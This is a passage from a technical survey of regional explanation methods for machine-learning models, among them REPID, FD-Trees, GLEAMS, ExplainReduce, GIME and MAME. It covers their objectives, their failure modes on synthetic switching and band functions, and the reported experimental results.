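where $c_i$ is the centred curve of instance $i$ and $\bar c_{\mathcal N}$ is the average curve in the set. The algorithm tries every threshold on every other feature, keeps the split with the smallest total $R$ in the two parts, and repeats the search within each part. It stops at a maximum depth or when a further split would help too little.

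Herbinger and colleagues prove that $R$ depends only on interactions, meaning the ways other features alter the effect of the feature of interest. On the same data as VINE, the algorithm split first on $x_3$ and then on $x_1$ in both halves. Splitting into these four regions removed 97.5% of the original variation between curves. In a model of survival on the Titanic, the regions depended mainly on sex, passenger class and fare. For men in the middle and lower classes, the predicted chance of survival fell steeply from birth to age 20 to 30. Splitting removed only 64% of the variation in this model, so the regional curves still hide considerable differences.

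REPID grows a separate tree for each feature, and these trees can split the space differently. On the switching function, the curves for $X_1$ have slope 1 or 0 depending on the sign of $X_6$, so one split at $X_6=0$ makes them identical within each half. But the curves for $X_6$ jump by $X_3+X_4-X_1-X_2$, and REPID can reduce this variation only by splitting on $X_1$ through $X_4$. A user interested in all six features would have to read several partitions of the same space.

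*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) introduces GADGET, which grows one tree for a whole set of features. GADGET works with partial dependence, SHAP values and accumulated local effects, the last of which avoids evaluating the model at unrealistic combinations of correlated features. In the paper's model of bicycle rentals, the effect of the hour differs between working days and other days, which the global curve does not show.

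*Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) presents FD-Trees, which search for regions where the model is nearly additive, meaning close to a sum of functions of one feature each. In an additive model, partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance (which measures the effect of scrambling a feature) all describe a feature's effect in the same way, so disagreement between them is a sign of interactions. One objective, the cost of exclusion, is the mean squared difference between the model and its additive part.

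On the switching function, the cost of exclusion is $1/3$. Splitting at $X_6=0$ reduces it to 0, splitting any of $X_1$ to $X_4$ at zero reduces it to 0.27, and splitting $X_5$ leaves it unchanged. Under k-means on the inputs, these six cuts are equally good. Laberge and colleagues tested their algorithm on a close variant of the switching function with one feature in each formula, and it placed the threshold at 0.02 instead of 0.

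This objective also avoids several of the false groups that clustering produces. The models $3X_1+X_2$ and $x^2$ are additive, so splitting gains nothing. For the function $X_2\cdot\operatorname{sgn}(X_1)$, a split at $X_1=0$ separates the two regimes, which R-LOCO's importances cannot distinguish. However, a leaf's explanation is a set of curves, one for each feature, instead of a short list of coefficients.

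Laberge and colleagues trained 60 random forests and boosted tree models on six real datasets and grew nine FD-Trees for each. The FD-Trees' regions reduced disagreement between explanation methods more than regions from random trees or from CART, a standard decision tree algorithm that groups instances with similar predictions. The advantage over CART is evidence that instances with similar outputs need not follow the same rule. But agreement between methods does not directly measure whether a user could predict the model's behaviour.

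*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) brings these methods into one framework and adds a second source of disagreement, correlated features. Some explanation methods credit a feature with the effects of other features it is correlated with. The paper's example is the model $f=3X_1X_2+X_3+2X_4$, where $X_2$ and $X_3$ are each −1 or 1 and $X_4$ tends to be higher when $X_3=1$. Splitting on $X_2$ separates two rules, because the slope of $X_1$ is 3 in one region and −3 in the other. Splitting on $X_3$ makes the explanation methods agree about $X_4$, but the slope of $X_4$ is 2 in both regions. The second kind of split helps to reconcile explanations without separating different rules, so a user should not take its boundary for a change in the model's behaviour.

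### The limits of box-shaped regions

A leaf of any of these trees is a box, defined by a few conditions such as $X_6\le0$ and $X_1>0.3$. A user can read the conditions, and a new instance always falls into exactly one leaf. This solves the matching problem if the regimes can be described well by boxes.

When a regime has several pieces, the tree cannot join them, so it needs three leaves for the band model, two of which have the same formula. Clustering the exact slopes gives two groups. Slanted boundaries are a bigger problem for the tree. If the formula depended on whether $X_5+X_6$ is positive, four boxes with cuts at the midpoints would leave half of the instances in boxes that mix both rules, and ten boxes would still leave a quarter.

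The algorithms also choose one split at a time, without looking ahead. Suppose a model uses $X_1+X_2$ when $X_5$ and $X_6$ have the same sign and $X_3+X_4$ otherwise. Four boxes describe it perfectly, but no first split reduces the cost of exclusion. After a cut at $X_5=0$, for example, both formulas are still equally common on each side. An algorithm that stops when a split brings no improvement would return one global explanation. Laberge and colleagues suggest looking several splits ahead.

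Amoukou and Brunel tested a version of R-LOCO that uses a tree to split the inputs so that importances vary little within each leaf. It identified 90% of the locally important features on the switching function, 73% on the second model and 50% on the interaction model. Clustering the importances without the tree raised these figures by 7, 13 and 17 percentage points. The true regimes are boxes in all three models, so the shape of the leaves cannot explain the difference, and the tree's choice of splits is a more likely cause.

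*GLEAMS* (Visani, Stanzione and Garreau, 2024) builds regions without using any local explanations. It queries the target model at points spread evenly over the input space, then divides the space into boxes and fits a linear surrogate in each. It keeps splitting the boxes until every surrogate reaches an $R^2$ of 0.95 or its box contains too few points. Explaining a new instance then only requires looking up its box, and the size of the box shows how far the explanation applies.

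However, GLEAMS does not limit the number of explanations, and filling the space evenly becomes harder as the number of features grows. Visani and colleagues used a rank correlation, with a maximum of 1, to measure whether the features with the largest coefficients also had the largest effect on the loss within a box. For a neural network that predicts wine quality, GLEAMS scored 0.77 and SHAP 0.53. On house prices and Parkinson's disease, which have more features, GLEAMS scored −0.19 and 0.01 for the same type of network, while SHAP scored 0.82 and 0.55. More query points might help, but Visani and colleagues did not have time to test this. GLEAMS also assumes every feature is continuous.

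### Selecting explanations instead of averaging them

ExplainReduce keeps a few of the existing local surrogates, so it doesn't need to average them. Besides minimising the average loss $L(S)$ of the retained set $S$, Seppäläinen and colleagues consider its coverage, the share of instances that at least one retained surrogate fits within a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$C(S)=\frac1N\Bigl|\Bigl\{j:\min_{i\in S}\ell\bigl(g_i(x_j),f(x_j)\bigr)\le\varepsilon\Bigr\}\Bigr| .$$

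A third version of the problem balances the two aims by maximising

$$U(S)=\lambda\,C(S)+(1-\lambda)\,\frac{L_{\text{base}}-L(S)}{L_{\text{base}}},\qquad |S|=K,$$

where $L_{\text{base}}$ is the loss of a simple starting point, such as a single model. Seppäläinen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 and found that the results did not depend much on it.

Checking every possible set would take too long, so the algorithm starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the surrogate that improves the objective most. Because the benefit of adding a given surrogate can only shrink as the set grows, a known theorem guarantees that the result reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

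The guarantee for the loss is weaker than it may seem because it applies to the improvement over the starting loss. If the starting loss is 1 and the best set reduces it to 0.05, the theorem only ensures a loss of at most 0.40. In practice the algorithm did much better, reaching on average 97% to 99% of the best coverage on four datasets where Seppäläinen and colleagues could also compute that best value.

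They also compared small sets of local explanations with the full set of 500, using test data about gas turbines, particle collisions and molecules. Five surrogates chosen by optimisation could match or exceed the fidelity of all 500. Running k-means and taking the surrogate nearest each centre did almost as well. Random choice also came close, though optimisation was consistently better. Much of the success therefore comes from the redundancy of local explanations. Optimisation's advantage over clustering was clearer when the initial pool was small.

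Each retained surrogate was the best fit for a single neighbourhood, so it may fit its whole group less well than a surrogate fitted to that group. In the $x^2$ example, the best single tangent explains 86% of the variance, compared with 94% for a refit. An analyst could refit each surrogate to its group afterwards.

The method also does not describe where each surrogate applies. It assigns a known instance to the surrogate with the lowest loss, but calculating the loss requires the target model's output. For a new instance, Seppäläinen and colleagues find the one with the nearest inputs among the few instances that the retained surrogates were originally fitted to explain, and use its surrogate. This worked for most test instances in a synthetic dataset with four groups of inputs and one linear rule for each. Such data also suit cluster-then-explain, so they are an easy test of the matching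 rule.

### Co-clustering instances and features

Pensa, Crombach and Peignier (2025) group the features at the same time as the instances. They start from a table of SHAP values with a row for each instance and a column for each feature, and look for groups of instances whose predictions depend on the same group of features. They choose the groups using Goodman and Kruskal's association measure, which is higher when knowing the instance group helps more to predict the feature group, or vice versa. They then fit a shallow decision tree to each group of instances, using only the relevant features. *Combining SHAP-driven Co-clustering and Shallow Decision Trees to Explain XGBoost*, by Pensa, Crombach and colleagues (2025), applies the same combination to boosted trees.

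On the switching function, the ideal result would match $X_1$ and $X_2$ to the instances where $X_6\le0$, and $X_3$ and $X_4$ to the rest. If the explanations involved only the active formula, the association between these groups would be a perfect 1. With absolute SHAP values, and leaving $X_6$ aside, a quarter of the total importance in each regime goes to the wrong pair of features, which reduces the association to 0.25. The correct grouping is still visible but much less distinct.

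Pensa and colleagues report that their trees explain random forests and boosted tree classifiers with competitive fidelity and are easier to understand than recent alternatives. Limiting each tree to a few features keeps it short. However, the groups depend on SHAP values, including their leakage from inactive rules. Another limitation is that a tree fitted within a group describes how the model makes decisions there but doesn't show which new instances belong to the group.

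## Learning groups, explanations and regions in one objective

Clustering explanations produces groups but not the regions where each group's explanation applies, so the analyst has to work those out afterwards. Gao and colleagues propose GIME (GroupwIse Model-agnostic Explanation), which chooses the groups, explanations and regions together by minimising one objective.

*Explaining Deep Learning Models* (2018) had already used a mixture of regressions to explain a deep network, with many training samples sharing one regression. That mixture has no fixed limit on the number of regressions, whereas GIME has a limit of $K$, set by the user.

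### From an assignment table to a formula

In the grouped objective, the matrix $O$ assigns each training instance to a group separately. The assignment doesn't have to follow any rule based on the input, so two almost identical instances can end up in different groups if this lowers the error. For example, a model with one feature $x$ might output $x$ if the second decimal of $x$ is even and $-x$ if it is odd. If $K=2$ and the altered copies stay very close to each instance, $O$ can match every training instance with the right formula, which brings the training error to zero. But a user who doesn't know about the second decimal can only guess which formula applies to a new instance.

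GIME replaces each row of the matrix with probabilities that depend on the input. Each explanation has a region with parameters $\psi_k$ and a density $p(x\mid\psi_k)$, which is high for inputs where the explanation should apply. Bayes' rule turns the densities into probabilities:

$$p_{ik}=\frac{p(x_i\mid\psi_k)\,\pi_k}{\sum_j p(x_i\mid\psi_j)\,\pi_j}.$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the prior probability of group $k$. Gao and colleagues set all the priors equal, so they cancel, but a user who prefers a few large regions could change them. The formula needs only the feature values of $x_i$, so it also works for a new instance without querying the target model.

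### The expected error

Write $L_{ik}$ for the error of explanation $k$ around instance $i$, measured as in LIME:

$$L_{ik}=\sum_{x'\in\mathcal N(x_i)}\omega(x_i,x')\bigl(f(x')-\theta_k^\top x'\bigr)^2 .$$

GIME's objective weights these errors by the probabilities:

$$\min_{\Theta,\Psi}\;J=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_{ik}L_{ik}+\lambda_1\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Omega(\theta_k)+\lambda_2\,\Omega(\Psi).$$

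$\Psi$ contains the region parameters. The first penalty counts the non-zero coefficients in each explanation, and the second is larger for regions that are harder to understand.

The double sum is the expected error of a user who picks one explanation at random for each instance, with probabilities $p_{ik}$. Suppose a model outputs 1 for an instance, and two equally likely explanations predict 0 and 2. The average prediction is correct, but each explanation is off by 1, so GIME counts an error of 1 where blending the explanations would give 0. GIME's error is more relevant because a user reads one explanation at a time. It also favors regions that assign each instance to one explanation with high probability, because moving probability to the explanation with the lowest $L_{ik}$ reduces the sum.

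### Regions defined by direction

Gao and colleagues considered a normal distribution for the regions but saw two problems. If a region involves only some of the features, its covariance matrix is singular and the normal density does not exist. Modelling how features occur together would also require a full covariance matrix for each region, and with the 43,548 features in their film review data, each matrix would have almost 1.9 billion entries.

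They chose the von Mises–Fisher distribution instead, which is defined on the surface of a unit sphere. GIME divides each instance by its length, so that only its direction from the origin remains, and uses the density

$$p(x\mid\psi_k)=C(\tau)\exp\!\left(\tau\,\varphi_k^\top\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}\right),\qquad \lVert\varphi_k\rVert=1 .$$

The vector $\varphi_k$ is the central direction of region $k$, and $\tau$ controls how tightly the density concentrates around it. All regions have the same $\tau$, so the constant $C(\tau)$ cancels in Bayes' rule, leaving

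$$p_{ik}=\frac{\exp(\tau\varphi_k^\top x_i/\lVert x_i\rVert)}{\sum_j\exp(\tau\varphi_j^\top x_i/\lVert x_i\rVert)} .$$

A user can read $\varphi_k$ much like an explanation. A large positive entry means instances in the region tend to have a high value of that feature, and a zero means the feature doesn't affect membership.

In the switching function, the negative and positive directions along the $X_6$ axis are suitable for two regions. With $\tau=10$, instance a, at $X_6=-0.1$, belongs to the correct region with probability 0.94. For instance c, at $X_6=-0.9$, the probability is above 0.999. Raising $\tau$ sharpens the boundary.

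The formula still makes a geometric assumption. Region $k$ is more likely than region $j$ when $\varphi_k^\top x>\varphi_j^\top x$, since the length of $x$ is the same on both sides. The inputs for which explanation $k$ is the most likely therefore form the set

$$R_k=\{x:(\varphi_k-\varphi_j)^\top x\ge 0\text{ for all }j\}.$$

Each condition describes a half-space whose boundary passes through the origin. If $x$ satisfies all the conditions, so does any positive multiple of $x$, so $R_k$ is a cone with flat sides and its tip at the origin. Unequal priors would curve the sides, but whether a point belongs to $R_k$ would still depend only on its direction.

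These cones are also Voronoi cells, because the vectors $\varphi_k$ all have length 1, so the one with the largest $\varphi_k^\top x$ is also the one nearest to $x$. The most likely regions therefore have the same kind of shape as those in cluster-then-explain, except that the centres must all be equally far from the origin. GIME's advantage is that it can use the model's behaviour to place the centres.

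Ignoring vector length is sensible for text, because a long review and a short one with the same mix of words point in nearly the same direction, and there is little reason to explain them differently. It is less sensible for medical measurements. If the features are standardised, the origin is the average patient, so someone slightly above average on every measurement gets the same region as someone far above average in the same proportions, even if the model uses a different rule for severe cases.

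Under this restriction, the regions cannot match the band model, which uses one formula when $X_6$ is between −0.5 and 0.5 and another outside that range. An instance with all six features at 0.2 lies inside the band and one with all six at 0.8 lies outside, but both are in the same direction from the origin, so no number of cones can separate them. Adding a constant feature equal to 1 would solve this by letting the boundaries avoid the origin of the original space. Three regions could then describe the band model exactly, although two would have the same formula. The constant would also give the surrogates an intercept, which they otherwise lack.

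### Alternating between regions and explanations

GIME starts by grouping the instances with k-means and fitting an explanation to each group. It then alternates between two steps.

In the region step, the explanations stay fixed and gradient descent adjusts the regions. Leaving aside the penalty and the requirement that $\varphi_k$ has length 1, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\varphi_k}=\tau\sum_i p_{ik}\Bigl(L_{ik}-\sum_j p_{ij}L_{ij}\Bigr)\frac{x_i}{\lVert x_i\rVert}.$$

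The bracket compares the error of explanation $k$ with the expected error for the same instance. When the error of explanation $k$ is lower than expected, the bracket is negative and $\varphi_k$ turns towards the instance. When it is higher, $\varphi_k$ turns away.

In the explanation step, GIME keeps the regions fixed and refits the surrogates. The objective then splits into $K$ separate regressions, and every instance $i$ contributes to each regression $k$ with weight $p_{ik}$. GIME limits the number of non-zero coefficients with the lasso, as LIME does.

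Gao and colleagues found that alternating in this way led to better solutions than using gradient descent on the regions and explanations at the same time.

### What alternation guarantees

Joint learning should let GIME fit the training data at least as well as cluster-then-explain. GIME starts with the k-means grouping and the first set of regressions, which is where cluster-then-explain stops. Each later step minimises the same objective over one set of unknowns, so it cannot raise the objective.

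This conclusion needs qualifying because GIME may not be able to reproduce the k-means groups. Suppose the instances form three clusters along a single feature, centred at −2, 0 and 2. K-means finds all three. But a line has only two directions from the origin, so GIME has to split the middle cluster between the two outer ones or give several explanations the same region. The guarantee therefore starts from GIME's first set of cones, which may fit worse than the k-means cells they replace. The explanation step is also approximate because the lasso can miss the best set of features, so the objective could rise unless the analyst rejects any step that raises it.

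Even when the steps lower the objective, they may stop at a local optimum, a solution that neither step can improve although a better one exists. A lower training error also doesn't ensure better fidelity on new instances. With 20 regions on the film reviews, GIME learns 870,960 entries for the region directions alone from 7,000 reviews. The penalties constrain these entries, but only a test on unseen data can show whether they constrain them enough.

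### GIME on the switching function

The true boundary of the switching function, $X_6=0$, passes through the origin, so two cones can describe its regimes perfectly. Whether GIME finds them depends on where it starts. The calculation below is original and follows from the definitions of the function and the method. It assumes $K=2$, unlimited data, altered copies spread symmetrically around each instance, and no penalties.

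K-means may start GIME from a cut at zero on any of the six features. After a cut on $X_5$, both regressions return the global surrogate, $\tfrac12(X_1+X_2+X_3+X_4)$. The two explanations then have the same error as each other on every instance, so each bracket in the gradient is zero, and so is the gradient for $\tau$. The region step therefore leaves the regions unchanged, and the explanation step returns the same two surrogates. GIME ends with the initial cut on $X_5$ and gives the user the same explanation for both regions.

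A cut on $X_1$ gives a more interesting result. The surrogates are now

$$\tfrac12(X_1+X_2+X_3+X_4)\mp0.375\,X_6 ,$$

with the minus sign where $X_1$ is positive. To see which one fits a given instance better, let $D=X_1+X_2-X_3-X_4$. The model's output differs from the shared part of the surrogates by $\tfrac12D$ if $X_6\le0$ and by $-\tfrac12D$ otherwise. When $D$ is positive, this difference always has the opposite sign to $X_6$, so the surrogate with $-0.375X_6$ fits better. When $D$ is negative, the other one does. The region step therefore moves the boundary from $X_1=0$ to $X_1+X_2=X_3+X_4$.

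Refitting changes the coefficients of $X_6$ to −0.7 and 0.7. The same comparison still gives the same boundary, so alternation stops. The fit has improved, but the boundary is in the wrong place. It is a local optimum, because tilting it slightly in any direction makes the fit worse even after the surrogates are refitted. Starts on $X_2$, $X_3$ and $X_4$ also lead to it.

| Feature that k-means cuts | Variance explained at the start | Final boundary | Variance explained at the end |
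|---|---|---|---|
| X6 | 100% | X6 = 0 | 100% |
| X1, X2, X3 or X4 | 57% | X1 + X2 = X3 + X4 | 75% |
| X5 | 50% | X5 = 0 | 50% |

The percentages treat each instance as belonging entirely to its most likely region. Only one of the six starts leads to the true regimes.

The explanations at the local optimum suggest that raising $X_6$ lowers the output when $X_1+X_2$ is greater than $X_3+X_4$. This is true on average, because crossing $X_6=0$ switches the model to the smaller sum. But a user would learn neither formula from them. For the instance b, the relevant surrogate predicts 0.23 while the model outputs −0.1, so the user would expect an approval when the model's output means a refusal.

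In a finite sample, the two surrogates from a cut on $X_5$ would differ slightly by chance, so the region step would start to move the boundary. At first, tilting the boundary towards $X_6=0$ reduces the error at the same rate as tilting it towards $X_1+X_2=X_3+X_4$. GIME may then move to the true regimes or to the local optimum, depending on which coefficients differ.

An analyst can guard against these outcomes by trying several starting positions, as with k-means alone, and keeping the result with the best fidelity on validation data.

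### Evidence from mixtures of experts

GIME closely resembles a mixture of experts, a model in which a gate distributes inputs among several simpler models, called experts. GIME's region formula acts as the gate and its surrogates as the experts. Research on training these mixtures therefore helps show how common bad local optima are likely to be in GIME.

*Breaking the gridlock in Mixture-of-Experts* (Makkuva, Oh and colleagues, 2018) studies a gate like GIME's, except that it does not divide the input by its length. The standard way to train such a mixture is expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating which expert produced each output and refitting the gate and the experts. Makkuva and colleagues generated 8,000 samples with ten features from mixtures of three or four linear experts, and ran EM from random starting values. EM often got stuck in a poor local optimum.

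Their own method avoids this by first estimating the experts from averages of products of the inputs and outputs, without any estimate of the gate. It then keeps the experts fixed and uses EM only for the gate, usually recovering the parameters in fewer than ten iterations. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, so the method isn't a ready replacement for GIME, but the result does show that learning everything together can be worse than learning the parts in a good order.

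In *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts*, Candocia, Varma and Davenport (2026) prove that joint training with a gradient version of EM can bring the error down to almost any chosen level if each true expert has its own well-separated cluster of inputs and the fitted mixture has surplus experts. For $m$ equally common true experts, the fitted mixture needs on the order of $m\log m$ experts, because their starting positions are random and each cluster must receive at least one. In experiments with 2 to 50 true experts, training rarely succeeded when there were many experts and the fitted number was close to the true one.

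This is awkward for GIME, which uses $K$ to limit how much a user has to read. With ten rules, $m\log m$ is about 23, and few users want to read 23 explanations to learn ten rules. But a mixture's surplus experts can be dropped after training. Candocia and colleagues fitted 16 experts to data from six and found that the gate concentrated on about six of them. They could drop the others without losing accuracy.

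This worked because the mixture could learn unequal prior weights. When a strong penalty encouraged equal use of all 16 experts, the success rate fell from 100% to between 25% and 45%, and nearly all of the experts had to be kept. GIME fixes its priors to be equal, but this restriction is milder because its regions can still differ in size. Learning the priors might still let an analyst start with more than $K$ groups and prune the extra ones. The switching function would remain difficult because its inputs form no clusters.

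### The six-dataset experiment

Gao and colleagues compared GIME with their versions of cluster-then-explain and explain-then-cluster on six datasets. For the three text datasets, the target model was BERT, a neural language model. It classified film reviews as positive or negative (Polarity), sentences as subjective or objective (Subjectivity), and news articles as being about Christianity or atheism (20 Newsgroup). For the three tabular datasets, the target model was support vector regression, which predicted the fuel consumption of cars (AutoMPG), the quality of wine, and crime in local communities.

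Each explanation could use 50 words for text or five features for tabular data. The table gives the root-mean-square error between the explanations and the target model on altered copies of unseen instances, averaged over five repeats.

| Dataset | Features | K | Explain-then-cluster | Cluster-then-explain | GIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity | 43,548 | 20 | 0.307 | 0.349 | 0.271 |
| Subjectivity | 17,478 | 20 | 0.370 | 0.408 | 0.365 |
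| 20 Newsgroup | 17,980 | 10 | 0.406 | 0.388 | 0.318 |
| AutoMPG | 7 | 4 | 0.368 | 0.157 | 0.127 |
| Wine Quality | 11 | 10 | 0.346 | 0.283 | 0.236 |
| Communities | 100 | 10 | 0.515 | 0.288 | 0.240 |

GIME had the lowest error on every dataset. On the tabular data, its error was 17% to 19% below that of cluster-then-explain. The reduction varied much more on text, and on Subjectivity its error was only 1.4% below that of explain-then-cluster. The standard deviations over the repeats were at most 0.004, so random variation between runs does not explain the differences, although the AutoMPG test set contained only 59 cars.

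The comparison also included MAPLE, a local explanation method that uses more training instances than LIME does. On the tabular data, it also included MAME, which *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (2020) introduced. MAPLE came closest to GIME on two datasets, with errors of 0.328 on 20 Newsgroup and 0.282 on Communities.

Neither cluster-then-explain nor explain-then-cluster was consistently better. Cluster-then-explain had the lower error on all three tabular datasets, by a wide margin on two. On text, explain-then-cluster had the lower error on Polarity and Subjectivity but not on 20 Newsgroup. However, its explanations agreed with the target model on the class more often on all three text datasets, for instance 77.0% of the time against 68.6% on 20 Newsgroup.

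The number of features may explain much of this. The 7,000 reviews are described by over 43,000 words, most of which are absent from any given review, so K-means has little information for grouping them. Similar cars are easier to group in AutoMPG, which has seven features.

The poor results of explain-then-cluster on tabular data may not be due to grouping by explanations. Gao and colleagues averaged the local explanations in each group, whereas their cluster-then-explain baseline fitted a new regression to the pooled samples, which is usually more faithful. The local explanations may also have been poor before they were averaged. A selection of LIME's individual explanations, without clustering, had errors of 0.415, 0.372 and 0.532 on the tabular datasets, higher than those of the clustered averages.

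On the AutoMPG data, for example, GIME divided the cars into four groups. The largest group, with 43% of the cars, was American cars with many cylinders. Their predicted fuel consumption depended least on the input features. The other groups were American cars with few cylinders, Japanese cars with small engines, and European cars with low acceleration values. The number of cylinders affected the prediction for Japanese cars but hardly at all for European ones.

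On 20 Newsgroup, Gao and colleagues varied the number of explanations, $K$, from 5 to 25. GIME's fidelity on unseen articles improved up to about 15 explanations and then slowly declined, although extra groups should make the training data easier to fit. This is evidence that lower training error need not mean better fidelity on new instances. GIME still did better than the other methods at each value of $K$.

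They also checked whether the region probabilities indicated how well the explanations fit. When GIME explained only the articles whose highest region probability exceeded a threshold, fidelity rose steadily as the threshold increased. A GIME user could therefore treat low probabilities for every region as a warning that none of the explanations may fit. For MAPLE and some other methods, a higher matching score did not always mean a better explanation.

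### The user study

Gao and colleagues also tested whether people could use the explanations. They hired five native English speakers, who studied each method's explanations along with information about where each explanation applied. This information was the region direction $\varphi_k$ for GIME, the centre of each group for cluster-then-explain and MAME, and an example instance for MAPLE.

The participants then received five test instances per method. For each instance, they chose the explanation they thought applied and predicted the model's output. On Polarity they predicted positive or negative, and on AutoMPG they chose one of four ranges. They did not know which method had produced the explanations.

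| Method | Polarity, correct match | Polarity, correct prediction | AutoMPG, correct match | AutoMPG, correct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIME | 92% | 84% | 96% | 92% |
| Cluster-then-explain | 68% | 64% | 84% | 76% |
| Explain-then-cluster | 76% | 68% | – | – |
| MAPLE | 72% | 76% | 80% | 80% |
| MAME | – | – | 80% | 76% |

GIME did best on all four measures, but the study was very small. Each figure is based on 25 answers, from five people and five instances, so one answer changes it by 4 percentage points. On Polarity, participants using GIME predicted 21 outputs correctly and those using MAPLE's explanations predicted 19. The largest lead over the next best method was four answers, for matching on Polarity. The answers are not fully independent, because each person gave five.

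For the matching scores, a "correct" match is presumably the explanation that the method would assign. If so, a high score shows that people could understand the region, but not that the explanation was faithful in that region. The prediction scores are more informative about the method as a whole, since they depend on the region, the explanation and the user's ability to apply both.

### Joint grouping or better matching?

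GIME worked better than the two baselines in the experiments, but the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of learning the groups and explanations together, because only GIME learned its regions as part of fitting. For both baselines, Gao and colleagues matched new instances to explanations by the nearest-centre rule, which performed best of three fixed rules on validation data.

This could matter a lot for explain-then-cluster, because its groups can be scattered across input space, as in the band model, where the nearest-centre rule fails even with perfect groups. GIME's lead over this baseline might therefore come from better groups, from refitting instead of averaging, or from learned regions, and the error table does not show how much each contributes.

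The comparison with cluster-then-explain is cleaner because k-means groups are already the cells around their centres, so the nearest-centre rule puts a new instance in the cell where the explanation was meant to apply. GIME's lead in this comparison must therefore come from its different regions or from the way it fits the explanations. But the regions differ in shape as well as in how GIME chooses them. Some of the gain, especially on text, may come from ignoring document length, which k-means could also do if the analyst normalised the inputs first.

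A more informative experiment would add the parts one at a time. The analyst could take the groups from either baseline, fit GIME's region formula to them, refit the explanations, and stop. Any further gain from alternating would then be due to joint learning. Reporting the test error after each round would give much the same information with little extra work.

Seo, Lin and Li (2021) show in *Mixture of Linear Models Co-supervised by Deep Neural Networks* that learning regions for finished groups is practical. They argue that closeness of inputs is a poor basis for grouping linear models, because the output should depend on the inputs in the same way throughout a group. They first cluster instances by their values in each layer of a trained network, then merge clusters in which the network behaves similarly. They then fit a mixture of normal distributions to each finished group as its region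 model, and use these models to assign new instances.

Cheng, Na and Li (2026), in *REALM*, go further and argue against learning the partition and the linear models jointly from the inputs. In their view, the gate can take over part of the prediction, so the regions need not match those of the network being explained. For example, the boundary in the local optimum on the switching function improves the fit, but the target model doesn't change its rule there.

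REALM instead trains a smaller network to imitate the original, groups instances by which of the smaller network's hidden units are active, and fits a linear model in each group. In one version, Cheng and colleagues also train a linear gate to reproduce the finished groups, use it to assign instances, and refit the linear models. Across six datasets, switching to the gate reduced predictive performance by at most 1.6%, and it slightly improved performance on two of them.

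These results make it plausible that a learned gate could close some of the gap between GIME and the simpler orders, but they don't test this directly. Cheng and colleagues compared the gate with their own cluster assignments rather than with joint learning, and measured accuracy on the true outcomes rather than fidelity to a target model. A linear gate also can't reproduce every partition. On Californian house prices, where REALM used 150 groups, the gate recovered the assignments much less accurately than on the other datasets.

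Cheng and colleagues also tested how much of the prediction came from the gate by replacing each linear model with a constant. Performance fell on all six datasets, so the groups alone did not account for the full model's performance. The same test on GIME would show how much of its fidelity comes from the explanations a user reads and how much from the boundaries between them.

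## Drawing explanations together while they are fitted: MAME and SLISEMAP

GIME fits one explanation to each of $K$ groups. MAME, introduced by IBM researchers in *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*, instead gives every instance its own explanation and pulls the explanations together while fitting them. Explanations that become equal form a group, so the analyst doesn't have to choose the number of groups in advance. Calculations below without a named source are original.

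### The fusion penalty

MAME gives instance $x_i$ a linear explanation $\theta_i$ and chooses all $N$ explanations together by minimising

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[\sum_{z\in\mathcal N(x_i)}\omega(x_i,z)\bigl(f(z)-\theta_i^\top z\bigr)^2+\alpha_i\lVert\theta_i\rVert_1\Bigr]+\beta\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}\lVert\theta_i-\theta_j\rVert_2 .$$

The first term is LIME's infidelity around each instance, and the second keeps each explanation sparse. The last term, the fusion penalty, adds up the differences between explanations. Each weight $w_{ij}$ reflects how strongly the analyst expects instances $i$ and $j$ to have similar explanations, and a weight of zero means the pair is not linked.

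With $\beta=0$ the objective splits into $N$ separate LIME problems. As $\beta$ rises, linked explanations move towards each other and merge until all instances share one. (If the links don't connect all the data, each connected part ends up with its own explanation.) Recording the merges gives a tree, with local explanations as its leaves, a global explanation at its root and group explanations in between. A user who wants four explanations reads the level that has four groups.

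Explanations merge only because the penalty uses distances rather than squared distances. The pull of an unsquared distance stays constant as two explanations approach each other, so they become exactly equal at some finite $\beta$. With squared distances the pull would weaken as they got closer, and they would never become exactly equal.

### Two and three instances

Leaving sparsity aside, let $\hat\theta_i$ be LIME's explanation of instance $i$ and $A_i$ the matrix that measures how far its altered copies spread. Up to a constant, MAME's objective is then

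$$\sum_i(\theta_i-\hat\theta_i)^\top A_i\,(\theta_i-\hat\theta_i)+\beta\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}\lVert\theta_i-\theta_j\rVert_2 .$$

Take the two instances from the earlier example of averaging and refitting, with slopes of 1 ($A=1$) and 3 ($A=9$), and link them. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$\theta_1=1+\frac{\beta}{2},\qquad \theta_2=3-\frac{\beta}{18}.$$

The first slope moves nine times as fast, because changing it reduces fidelity less. At $\beta=2$ the slopes are 2 and 2.89, and at $\beta=3.6$ they meet at 2.8, the slope that refitting gave.

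With three instances, fidelity can also change which instances merge. Suppose LIME's slopes are 0, 1 and 3, $A$ is 9, 9 and 1, and the first instance is linked to the second and the second to the third. The table compares MAME with the same procedure when every $A$ equals 1, so that only the distances between slopes matter.

| Stage | MAME | All A equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 1, 3 |
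| First merge | 0.22, 1, 1 (at β = 4) | 1, 1, 2 (at β = 2) |
| All merged | 0.63 (at β = 11.4) | 1.33 (at β = 3.3) |

MAME merges the second slope with the third, even though the second is closer to the first. The third instance's samples provide little information about its slope, so changing that slope adds little error. With the best slope for each of the two groups, MAME's grouping adds 3.6 to the squared error, while grouping the second instance with the first adds 4.5.

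After a merge, the fusion penalty still shifts the group's explanation away from its best fit. At $\beta=4$ the merged pair has slope 1, although 1.2 would fit its samples best. MAME therefore finishes by refitting an explanation to each group in the tree without the penalty.

### What the links encode

An analyst can use the weights to add knowledge of the subject, for example by linking pumps from the same manufacturer. When they had no such knowledge, the IBM researchers sorted the instances by the target model's prediction and linked each one to the next. They reasoned that similar predictions should have similar explanations.

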